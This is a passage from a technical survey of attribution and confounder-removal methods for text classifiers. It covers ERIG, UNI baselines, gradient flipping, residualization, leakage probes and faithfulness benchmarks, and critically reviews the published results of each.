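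ERIG was tested only on images, and its formula has a drawback that would matter for text. Squaring the gradient removes its sign and gives every input a positive weight, even one with no effect. The table shows the consequences for the running example, "Refund my order, thanks", with attributions for complaint against question, word counts as inputs and a zero baseline.

| Word | Integrated Gradients | ERIG, τ = 3 | ERIG, τ = 0.1 |
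|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| thanks | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| order | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| my | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

All three columns add up to 0.5. With $\tau = 3$, however, "thanks" appears to support complaint, and "order" scores almost as high, although the contrast between the two classes had correctly reduced it to zero. A lower temperature removes most of these false scores, but it also hides that "thanks" counts against complaint. The paper's appendix discusses a signed version, which would be a better starting point for text classifiers.

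### Arbitrary baselines

The baseline is another source of misleading scores. Integrated Gradients always gives a score of zero to an input that equals the baseline. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, show that a black baseline makes it hard to detect important dark parts of an image, and that blurred and noisy baselines cause similar problems for blurred and noisy images. In the text experiments described earlier, switching between a zero baseline and one made from mask tokens changed how often Integrated Gradients found the planted token.

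Choi and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each input. Their method, UNI, makes a temporary copy of the classifier with parameters $\theta$ and changes them by one step that increases the loss on the input $x$:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert} .$$

This copy has partly "unlearned" the input. UNI then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the input that makes the original classifier's probabilities for $x + \delta$ match the copy's probabilities for $x$. It applies Integrated Gradients to the original classifier with $x + \delta$ as the baseline. The default settings are ten search steps, a change of length 0.25 and 15 steps along the path.

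UNI did well on six image classifiers. When Choi and colleagues added pixels to an empty image in order of importance, the classifiers' average confidence over the whole process was 0.56 to 0.71 with UNI and 0.21 to 0.38 with Integrated Gradients. When they deleted pixels in the same order, the averages were 0.06 to 0.19 for UNI and 0.10 to 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, where lower is better. Adversarial Gradient Integration did slightly better than UNI in the deletion test on two classifiers.

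UNI's attributions also changed less when Choi and colleagues altered the images to disrupt the explanation without changing the predicted class, but the rank correlation between the scores before and after the attack was only about 0.3. The paper reports identical results for two very different classifiers, ResNet-18 and Swin Transformer, in both tests of this kind, which suggests a copying error.

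UNI's baselines may still contain evidence for the predicted class. They reduced the classifiers' confidence by 70% to 95%, but by a standard measure of visual similarity they were almost identical to the original images. Barely noticeable changes that greatly affect a classifier are typical of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. UNI may therefore start its path in one of the directions that Melamed and Caruana try to filter out.

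The paper's preliminary experiment on language models raises the same concern. Choi and colleagues moved the embeddings of 100 prompts to an unlearned baseline, but converting the changed embeddings back to the nearest tokens returned the original prompts. An attribution from this baseline shows how the output responds to a slight shift in the embeddings, not to the removal of the words.

They then compared fast, gradient-based estimates with the actual effect of replacing the models' internal activations one at a time. The estimates were closer to the measured effects when they used UNI's baseline instead of a random one, with distances of 3.12 versus 6.64 for Pythia-1b, 15.26 versus 35.00 for GPT2-medium, and 5.25 versus 10.17 for Llama-3.2-1B. They did not test a zero or mask-token baseline, the usual alternatives for text, and they used generative models instead of classifiers.

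### Why a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the input, reduces noise from any source. For text, it perturbs the embeddings, so the copies usually don't correspond to any actual sentence. Averaging also can't remove a distractor. The linear model at the start of this section has the gradient $(1, -1)$ everywhere, so the averaged gradient is also $(1, -1)$.

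Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies of each image, with several path methods, including IDGI, which distributes the output changes in proportion to the squared gradients. The table shows four of their measures for the image classifier ResNet101. The insertion score is the classifier's average confidence as pixels are added in order of importance, and object overlap compares the highlighted region with the object's outline. The last two columns show how much the attribution changes when the image is changed slightly at random, in absolute terms and relative to the size of the scores.

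| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Object overlap (higher is better) | Absolute change (lower is better) | Relative change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.000086 | 1.1 |

On all six ImageNet classifiers in the study, SmoothGrad's maps were less noisy than those of Integrated Gradients and overlapped more with the object, but they did worse in tests of identifying the pixels that raised or lowered the classifier's confidence. A person looking at the maps would probably still prefer SmoothGrad. IDGI, by contrast, had the highest insertion score and the lowest overlap on ResNet101.

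ERIG's advantage in stability depends heavily on the measure. Its absolute change is about 8,000 times smaller than that of Integrated Gradients, but its relative change is only 28 times smaller. Part of the 8,000-fold difference is probably due to ERIG's tiny scores, since it divides the output change among all the pixel values. The paper's noise measure has the same weakness because it is the negative logarithm of the estimated noise variance. Dividing every score by 10 improves it by 2 without changing any pixel's rank.

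As $\tau$ increases, ERIG approaches the extreme case, a map that gives every input the same score. In Myana and colleagues' tests, the noise measure kept improving at high temperatures, while ranking accuracy and overlap with the object declined. They warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

Smoothness is an even poorer guide for text than for images. Abrupt differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels are suspicious because the pixels often belong to the same object, but neighbouring words often have completely different functions. In "The parcel did not arrive", a classifier may depend on "not" and hardly use "did", and a smoother attribution would blur this difference.

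## Testing whether the confounder is gone and the wanted words remain

Removing a confounder may leave part of it behind or remove useful words too. Either can happen even when the lexicon contains no brand names, because the remaining words may still reveal the brand or have little to do with the outcome. The tests therefore have to measure how much the lexicon helps predict the outcome, and how much information about the confounder remains in the words and in the encoder.

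### What a lexicon adds to the confounder

To compute $I(L)$, the informativeness coefficient mentioned earlier, for a lexicon $L$, the analyst first fits a model that predicts the outcome $Y$ from the confounders $C$ alone. A second model also receives $L(T)$, the words of the lexicon that occur in text $T$. The coefficient is the fall in prediction error on held-out texts:

$$I(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C])^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C, L(T)])^2\big] .$$

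If the outcome is a class, Pryzant and colleagues replace the squared error with cross-entropy. Their papers on deconfounded lexicons and on advertisements both print the two terms in the opposite order, which would give a useful lexicon a negative value. This is probably a misprint, because the tables in the advertisement paper contain positive values and the evaluation procedure in the deconfounded lexicon paper subtracts the terms in the right order.

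For example, suppose 100 of 200 advertisements are Acme's, and only these contain the word "Acme". The phrase "free shipping" appears in half of Acme's advertisements and half of the others.

| Brand | "Free shipping" | Advertisements | With many clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | yes | 50 | 45 |
| Acme | no | 50 | 25 |
| Other | yes | 50 | 25 |
| Other | no | 50 | 5 |

The best predictions from the brand alone are 70% for Acme and 30% for the others, with a cross-entropy of 0.611. Adding the phrase changes them to 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.509, so the lexicon "free shipping" has $I(L) = 0.102$. The lexicon "Acme" has $I(L) = 0$ because the first model already has the brand as an input.

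The directed coefficient $I'(L, x)$ is $I(L)$ times the lexicon's average log-odds for class $x$. "Free shipping" and "Acme" each occur in 100 advertisements, 70 of which got many clicks, so both have log-odds of 0.85. But the directed coefficient is 0.086 for "free shipping" and 0 for "Acme".

However, neither coefficient directly penalizes a brand name. A lexicon with both "free shipping" and "Acme" scores the same as one with "free shipping" alone. Including the brand name lowers the score only if the lexicon has a fixed size and a more useful word could have taken its place. Pryzant and colleagues compare only lexicons of equal size, since the full vocabulary would otherwise always score highest. They also report how strongly the selected words are associated with each confounder, which tests more directly whether the confounder is gone.

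$I(L)$ measures prediction, and reading it as a causal effect requires strong assumptions. Pryzant and colleagues show that, under two conditions, the coefficient of the complete text equals the variation in the outcome that the text causes. The recorded confounders must account for everything that affects both text and outcome, and swapping one text for another must always have the same effect when the confounders stay the same. The second condition fails if, for instance, "luxury" helps one of a jeweller's advertisements and hurts another.

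### An experiment with search advertisements

Pryzant and colleagues used both coefficients to compare six methods on 16,242 search advertisements for apparel, 70,016 for jobs and 32,398 for real estate. The texts were headlines averaging nine or ten words. Each advertisement's click-through rate, the share of views over 90 days that led to a click, was at either the 97.5th or the 2.5th percentile. The confounder was the brand, which they identified by the customer account and the host name of the landing page.

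Six methods each selected 50 words for high click-through rates and 50 for low ones. The methods were the convolutional selector with gradient flipping, the Directed Residualization Selector, the attention weights of an LSTM trained with flipping, a plain regression on the words, a regression with the brand as an extra input, and a two-step residualized regression. The table gives $I'$ for single words, and the paper multiplies these values by ten for readability.

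| Method | Apparel, high | Apparel, low | Jobs, high | Jobs, low | Real estate, high | Real estate, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional flipping | 1.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Directed residualization | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Regression with brand | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Plain regression | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
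| Attention with flipping | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Two-step regression | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

One of the two new selectors is best in every column except the last. The 0.03 for the two-step regression on low-click jobs is probably a misprint, since the factors listed beside it, 0.36 and 0.82, multiply to 0.30. The tables give no margins of error, so small differences, such as 0.25 against 0.24, mean little.

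The convolutional selector's lead on high-click apparel comes entirely from direction, since its words have average log-odds of 1.28, compared with 0.84 for directed residualization. The two methods' words have the same $I$, 1.19 on the inflated scale. Because the log-odds are not adjusted for brand, this lead is not evidence that the selector controls better for the confounder. On high-click jobs, the selector's $I$ is only 0.17, the second lowest of the six methods.

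Residualization leads on high-click jobs, but by less than Pryzant and colleagues suggest. For single words, it has the best product of $I$ and log-odds, but not the highest value of either. The regression with brand as an input has a higher $I$ (0.71 against 0.61), and the convolutional selector has higher log-odds (1.33 against 0.67). Pryzant and colleagues nevertheless describe residualization's job-related words as more influential and more strongly associated with their class than those of any other method.

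With phrases of up to four words, the two new selectors again did best on high-click apparel, scoring 1.68 for residualization and 1.55 for flipping, compared with at most 0.43 for the other methods. On high-click real estate, they hardly improved on plain regression (0.12 and 0.11 against 0.11, without the tenfold inflation). Under residualization, the phrases for high-click jobs had average log-odds of 3.63, which corresponds to about 97% of a phrase's occurrences being in high-click advertisements. A proportion this high can arise when one advertiser repeats a phrase in many similar headlines. The paper does not report how many advertisers used each phrase, so it is unclear how widely these results apply.

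Counting retailer names tests more directly whether the brand is gone. In the apparel lexicons, the names of fashion retailers appeared in 6.5% of the entries from residualization, 8.5% from convolutional flipping, 9% from attention with flipping, 13% from two-step regression, 19% from regression with brand and 23% from plain regression. This order differs from that of the coefficients, so a lexicon's informativeness does not show whether it is free of brand names. Regression with brand has an $I$ of 0.99 for high-click single words despite its many retailer names, while attention with flipping has few retailer names but an $I$ of only 0.35.

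### What flipping contributed

The methods also differ in their encoders and in how they score words, so comparing them does not show how much of the convolutional selector's advantage comes from gradient reversal. When Pryzant and colleagues switched off only the gradient reversal layer, $I$ fell by 0.24 on average, a statistically significant change. The average log-odds fell by 0.03, which was not significant.

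The paper does not state the scale of the 0.24 drop, but the figure must include the inflated values. Without the inflation, the selector's average $I$ over all the tables is only about 0.08, so it could not fall by 0.24 and stay positive. The average of the printed values is 0.46. If the ablation used that average, flipping roughly doubled the coefficient.

The dataset's design makes this improvement harder to interpret. The two advertisements in each pair had the same landing page, so the brand alone did not help predict the outcome. This pairing removed most of the confounding before any method was applied, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well flipping would work on unbalanced data.

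The pairing also changes what a brand name in a lexicon means. If "Acme" occurs in both headlines of a pair, it cannot explain why one did better. It can be predictive only if it occurs in just one of the headlines, and in that case mentioning the brand may itself have attracted clicks. The correlation would not be spurious, but a researcher looking for advice that works for any advertiser would still want to exclude the name.

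Flipping might have helped for a different reason. Words that many brands use occur in more advertisements than one retailer's name does, so 50 such words cover more of the data. This would raise $I$ even when brand and outcome are unrelated, though the paper does not test this explanation.

The experiment also controlled only for brand. Popular items of clothing often had high scores, and Pryzant and colleagues note that they did not model other influences, such as the advertisement's position on the page or the users' demographics. They compared only advertisements with very high or very low click-through rates, so the results may not apply to ordinary advertisements.

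### Which words get a paper accepted

*What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021) applies residualization to a confounder that is itself a text. Fytas and colleagues studied about 1,300 reviews of 427 papers submitted to ICLR 2017, a machine-learning conference. A paper's subject can affect both the words in a review and the chance of acceptance. The data had no subject labels, so they used each paper's abstract instead. Their network makes a preliminary prediction from an embedding of the abstract and then improves it with the review.

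The experiment compared 50-word lexicons from networks trained with and without residualization. The outcome was whether the reviewer recommended acceptance for individual reviews, and the final decision for reviews by the conference chairs. The F1 scores, which average performance on the two classes, come from simple regressions on the words in the lexicon, with or without the abstract. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for residualization.

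| Texts and source of the word scores | $I(L)$ | F1, words only | F1, words and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, attention | 0.025 → 0.091 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
| Reviews, LIME | 0.012 → 0.030 | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Reviews, word counts | 0.004 → 0.013 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Chairs' reviews, attention | 0.186 → 0.211 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

$I(L)$ rose in all four comparisons. In three of the four rows, the F1 scores also follow the pattern expected from successful residualization. The new lexicon predicts worse on its own because it has lost words that revealed the subject, but better when combined with the abstract because the replacement words add new information.

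The improvement in F1 from 0.60 to 0.64 is small for a test set of only 38 papers with roughly 130 reviews. It amounts to about five more correct predictions. Residualization removed "gan", "lda" and "variational" from the attention lexicon but kept "adagrad", the name of a training algorithm. Fytas and colleagues cite "novelty" as evidence that reviewers value originality. However, that word was also in the ordinary lexicon, and because attention weights have no sign, it could come from complaints about a lack of novelty.

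Author identity may also be a confounder, because the reviewers knew who had written each paper and a famous name could have influenced both the wording and the verdict. Adjusting for a detailed text embedding may leave too few comparable cases. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out the extreme case, adjusting for the full representation of the text under study, because that representation already determines the feature whose effect the analyst wants to measure. Fytas and colleagues avoid this case by taking the confounder from a different text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) proposes selecting only the tokens needed to adjust for the confounder.

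### Flipping and residualization on new domains

Chen and colleagues compared flipping with residualization in the tests on new domains described earlier. Residualization has an advantage in these tests because the domain's contribution is a separate term, which they set to zero for a domain missing from the training data. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points.

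| Task | Logistic regression, residualization | Logistic regression, flipping | RoBERTa, residualization | RoBERTa, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of news articles | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −39.7 |
| Date of scientific abstracts | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.9 | −7.2 |
| Scores of Amazon reviews | +0.2 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Sentiment | +0.1 | −0.9 | +2.8 | −10.5 |

Residualization never lowered performance by more than half a point, so it was the safer choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two methods bring little or no benefit on new domains. This is a fair summary of most of the table, but flipping gained 3.7 points with logistic regression, and residualization gained 2.8 points with RoBERTa. Both gains were fairly consistent across the held-out domains, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.2 points.

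A classifier can be less accurate on a new domain because the classes are more or less common there, even if it no longer relies on the confounder. Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers whose constant terms depended on how common each class was in the domain. Given the correct class frequencies for the new domain, these classifiers were 0.7 to 4.8 points more accurate than the ordinary ones. Estimating the frequencies from 250 labelled texts gave similar results in most cases.

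### When the confounder head fails but the confounder is still there

During training with gradient flipping, the confounder head's accuracy usually falls to chance, but the encoder may still represent the confounder. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested for this by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the confounder from the encoder's output. If the probe does better than chance, the output still contains information about the confounder, which is called leakage.

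They trained LSTM encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The confounders were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording to distinguish African-American from Standard American English, so race was especially easy to recognize from the text. All the classes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

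For sentiment and race, the confounder head had an accuracy of 49.0% after 50 rounds of training. A probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder was not trained on, the probe reached 59.7%. The table gives the results for all combinations, in percent.

| Outcome and confounder | Probe, ordinary encoder | Probe, flipped encoder | Outcome accuracy, ordinary | Outcome accuracy, flipped |
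|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

In every case, flipping removed some but not all of the information about the confounder. The confounder head is a poor test of how much remains, because the encoder trains at the same time and can keep changing how it represents the confounder. For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues trained their encoder against heads from several rounds.

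Elazar and Goldberg tried to prevent the leakage with larger confounder heads, stronger flipping and several heads at once. With five heads, the probe's accuracy for sentiment and race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the best setting differed between tasks and no setting removed the confounder completely. With ten heads, the encoder could not learn the outcome at all.

Elazar and Goldberg also looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of two encoders, one that leaked a lot and one that leaked little. With the leaky encoder's word embeddings and the other encoder's LSTM, the probe reached 59.3%. With the parts exchanged, it reached 67.8%, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined the words. An analyst who checks the words in an attribution one by one could therefore miss it. Tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly also contained significantly rarer words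 than tweets on which the probes did no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words receive too few updates during training to lose their association with one group. A rare brand name might survive flipping for the same reason.

However, a probe can exaggerate the problem. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) worked with Elazar to re-examine the mention-detection results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the probe generalized poorly to new tweets, whether from the same source or from others, which suggests that it had learned peculiarities of the sample. A probe trained on the ordinary encoder did not generalize to new samples either. The gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, so a probe might have learned to recognize some of them individually. The result for sentiment and race is more robust in this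 respect because it held on unseen tweets.

### Checking a classifier step by step

An analyst should first freeze the trained encoder and fit new probes to predict the confounder from its output. These should include a linear probe, one with a hidden layer and a larger network, because a linear probe may miss information that a nonlinear outcome head could still use. Each probe needs several random starting points. Fitting the same probes on an ordinary encoder shows how much information there was to remove.

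The probe's data must be balanced so that the outcome does not reveal the confounder. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets in which one group wrote 80% of one sentiment class but only 20% of the other, and they balanced the data for the probe. On unbalanced data, the probe could have predicted the group from the sentiment alone. The test texts should also come from new authors or advertising campaigns. With two equally common brands and 1,000 test texts, chance accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 51% is no evidence of a leak but 56% is. An accuracy of 44% is equally strong evidence, because reversing the predictions would give 56%.

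A successful probe shows that the encoder represents the brand. It does not show that the outcome head uses the brand, as the earlier example with two convolutional filters demonstrated. If every probe fails, the attributions are less likely to contain the brand, although a stronger probe might still find it in the encoder. The analyst should also measure how strongly the selected words are associated with the brand, because a probe of the encoder does not test the lexicon.

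The next check is the accuracy of the outcome head, because an encoder that gives every text the same representation would hide the brand perfectly. Elazar and Goldberg came close to this at λ = 5, where sentiment accuracy fell to 50%. Some loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier is acceptable if brand and outcome are related. $I(L)$ helps to distinguish this loss from the removal of useful words, because its regression includes the brand as an input.

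The analyst can then test the classifier on data in which the confounder is related differently to the outcome. Suppose half the training messages are about Acme, and 80% of these are complaints, compared with 20% of the others. In a reversed test set, the proportions are 20% and 80%. Complaints make up half of both sets, so a change in class frequencies cannot explain a change in accuracy. A classifier that uses only the brand would fall from 80% accuracy to 20%. One that uses only wording would do equally well on both sets, provided it is equally accurate for all four combinations of brand and outcome. If accuracy is clearly higher on the reversed set, flipping may have overcorrected, so that "Acme" now counts as evidence against a complaint.

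Finally, the analyst should repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and values of λ. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with sentiment and race, stronger flipping did not reliably remove more:

| λ | Probe accuracy for race | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| 1.5 | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 65.8% |
| 5 | – | 50.0% |

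The probe did best at λ = 3, the strongest setting at which the encoder still learned the outcome, though differences of a point or so may be due to chance. The documentation for Pryzant and colleagues' software, as copied on the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, warns that the method is sensitive to settings such as the number of training steps and advises trying several to get the best scores. The analyst should choose the settings on one set of texts and calculate the final $I(L)$ on another, since the highest of many scores is likely to be partly luck. The analyst should also compare the lexicons from the different runs. If "free shipping" appears in nine out of ten and "official site" in only two, the second phrase may be there because of the random seed.

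## Testing whether the cleaned attributions describe the model

A cleaned attribution can pass the previous section's tests of the lexicon and the encoder and still misdescribe the classifier. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it correctly describes how the classifier uses words. For example, if "refund" scores 1.0 for "complaint" against "question", the classifier should use that word to tell the two classes apart. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows beforehand which words a network uses, so researchers either build cases where they do know or change the text and see how the output changes.

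### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues create a case with a known answer by planting tokens in the training data. They pick tokens that do not occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1", and insert one at a random position in a copy of a randomly chosen text. They label the copy 0 or 1 according to the token, regardless of the text's content. The copies enlarge the training data by 20%. They train one classifier on the enlarged data and another of the same type on the original data.

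Two checks establish that the first classifier relies on the plants. On a test set where every text contains a plant, the first classifier must label nearly every text correctly, and the second must do no better than chance. In the experiments, the classifiers trained with plants reached at least 99.7% accuracy and the others reached 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points on each dataset, so the classifiers had also learned the real task.

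Besides the single token, Bastings and colleagues planted two kinds of token pairs, because real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" consist of several words. In one kind, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third token is also present. In the other, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. They also inserted single tokens from these pairs into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reliably predict the label.

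They then measured what share of the planted tokens each method ranked in the top position for a single token, or the top two for a pair. The datasets were SST2, with sentences of about 20 tokens; IMDB, with reviews about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The table gives the results for IMDB. Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM.

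| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 99% | 87% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Gradient × input | 59% | 35% | 50% | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99% | 62% | 61% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99% | 77% | 71% | 100% | 66% | 80% |

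Testing with a single token hides most of the differences between the methods. All four found that token in the LSTM, but gradient × input found only 35% of the tokens when the rule needed a second one. The gradient norm works better on BERT than on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make the gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. All the results come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

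Explaining the probability instead of the logit changed the results only for Integrated Gradients. For one token, with BERT on IMDB, its success rate fell from 99% to 80%. In a binary classifier, the gradients of the probability and the logit for any one text differ only by a positive factor, but Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from points where this factor varies.

When the planted signal is a pair of tokens, the two checks can't show whether the classifier uses both. Every text in the artificial test set contains the complete pair, so a classifier that ignored the context token would also score 100%. The gradient norm scored about 50% on the LSTM, which means it typically found one of the two tokens. Either the norm missed the other token or the LSTM hardly needed it. The other methods scored higher on ordered pairs, which supports the first explanation.

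These datasets have only two classes, so they cannot be used to test whether a method removes evidence that some classes share. With three classes, such as complaint, question and praise, an analyst could plant one token in complaints and questions but never in praise, and plant other tokens that separate complaints from questions. A contrastive attribution for complaint against question should rank the separating tokens first and give the shared token a score near zero. For complaint against praise, it should give the shared token a high score.

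### Gendered words with a known role

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) avoids artificial tokens by rewriting ordinary sentences. It uses female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The classifier has to identify which version it is given. Because the versions are otherwise the same, only the altered words are related to the label. A second dataset alters every gendered word, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle".

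Mass accuracy is the sum of the altered words' scores after all the scores in a sentence are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the altered words "she" and "her" get 0.5 and 0.2, the mass accuracy is 0.7. The measure does not penalize a method for finding only one of several relevant words, since the classifier may need only one. It also does not account for which class a word supports.

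In the revised benchmark, *GECOBench* (2026), Wilming and colleagues compare eight attribution methods on several versions of BERT, which differ in how much of the network they trained for the task. Integrated Gradients had the highest mass accuracy on every version. Most methods stayed below 0.25 when only the words for the sentence's subject differed. On a small attention network without pretraining, nearly all methods scored higher, and gradient × input came first.

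This is consistent with the gradient norm's success with planted tokens in BERT, because the correct attributions differ between the two tests. If BERT has learned from its pretraining texts that "kitchen" suggests a woman, and uses the word when classifying, a faithful attribution must give "kitchen" a score. That score lowers the attribution's mass accuracy, because the word is unrelated to the label in this dataset. Wilming and colleagues say that they test for statistical association with the label.

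They found that retraining or fine-tuning the word embeddings raised mass accuracy, and they conclude that gender bias in the embeddings had distorted the attributions. But the classifiers also became more accurate. On the dataset with altered subjects, accuracy rose from 90.2% with only the final layer trained to 96.6% with new embeddings as well, so part of the gain in mass accuracy may come from better classification.

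The highest scores on GECOBench come from a baseline that uses no classifier and scores each word by its covariance with the label in the data. A method can therefore score highest without describing any model. The benchmark is suitable for testing whether a method picks out words related to the outcome, which is what distractor filtering is meant to do, but not for testing whether attributions are faithful to the model.

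### Removing words and watching the output

An analyst who has to explain an existing classifier cannot plant anything in its training data. The usual alternative is to remove the highest-ranked words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness asks whether the prediction needs the selected words, and sufficiency asks whether these words are enough for it. With $r$ for the selected words and $p$ for the probability of the predicted class,

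$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r) .$$

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For the message "Refund my order, thanks", the attribution for the complaint logit ranks "order" first, while the attribution for the log-odds ranks "refund" first. The model assigns the full message a 0.55 probability of being a complaint.

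| Selected word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| refund | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.69 | −0.14 |

"Refund" is the better choice on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the model gives complaint a higher probability from that word alone than from the whole message, where "thanks" lowers the probability.

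The test works well here because the classifier adds up a score for each word. A transformer processes each word in context, and a text with words removed is unlike anything in its training data. If the probability falls, the cause may be the unusual text more than the missing word.

### Two similar classifiers with different scores

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how badly this can distort the results. They replace tokens with an unknown-word token, in order of Integrated Gradients score, until the predicted class changes. Their fidelity score is one minus the average share of tokens they had to replace.

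One example is "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 99.1%. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers this to 71.7%. Masking "the" and "and" as well raises it to 94.8%, although "words" is the only word left. The predicted class never changes, so this text gets the worst possible score however good the attribution is.

They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a closely related network, on four datasets. In each cell, the first percentage is for BERT and the second is for RoBERTa.

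| Dataset | F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0, 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0, 86.0 |
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0, 94.0 |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5, 14.0 |

On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity score is more than twice as high. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa is therefore arguably better for keeping the same prediction after words are deleted, but this lowers its fidelity score.

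To find out why the scores vary, Crothers and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations of complete and masked texts. For the short film-review sentences, masking two tokens was enough to move the representations far from those of normal sentences. They infer that this shift causes the erratic predictions. The comparison makes that likely but does not prove it, since they did not change the representations directly and observe the effect.

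They advise using masking scores only to compare different explanations of the same model. This matters for gradient flipping and every other method that retrains the classifier. A higher fidelity score for the flipped classifier than for the ordinary one does not show that its attributions are more faithful, because the flipped classifier may just react more strongly to gaps.

### Filling the gaps with real words

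Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps left by masked tokens. The classifier is Gemma-2b, a small language model, which they test in two versions, one fine-tuned for each dataset and one that follows general instructions. For each text, they compute contrastive attributions for the predicted label against the second most likely label, the foil. They mask the top 10% of tokens and ask the editor to complete the text so that it fits the foil. If the prediction does not switch to the foil, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. They consider an attribution method more faithful if fewer tokens have to be masked to switch the prediction.

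They compared this procedure with cruder replacements by counting unusual texts, defined as those less likely under the classifier's own language model than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of unusual texts in SST-2 when tokens were selected by gradient norm.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Three different editors | 0.4–1.1 | 1.4–8.3 |
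| Deleting the tokens | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Blocking attention to them | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6 | 97.5 |

With the instruction-following version, the three editors also ranked the attribution methods in largely the same order. The other replacements produced rankings that differed from the editors' and from one another's.

The very small numbers for the fine-tuned version seem to conflict with the results of Crothers and colleagues, who found that masked texts are unusual for fine-tuned classifiers too, but the measures differ. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural language, so the model's likelihoods may not show that a text is odd.

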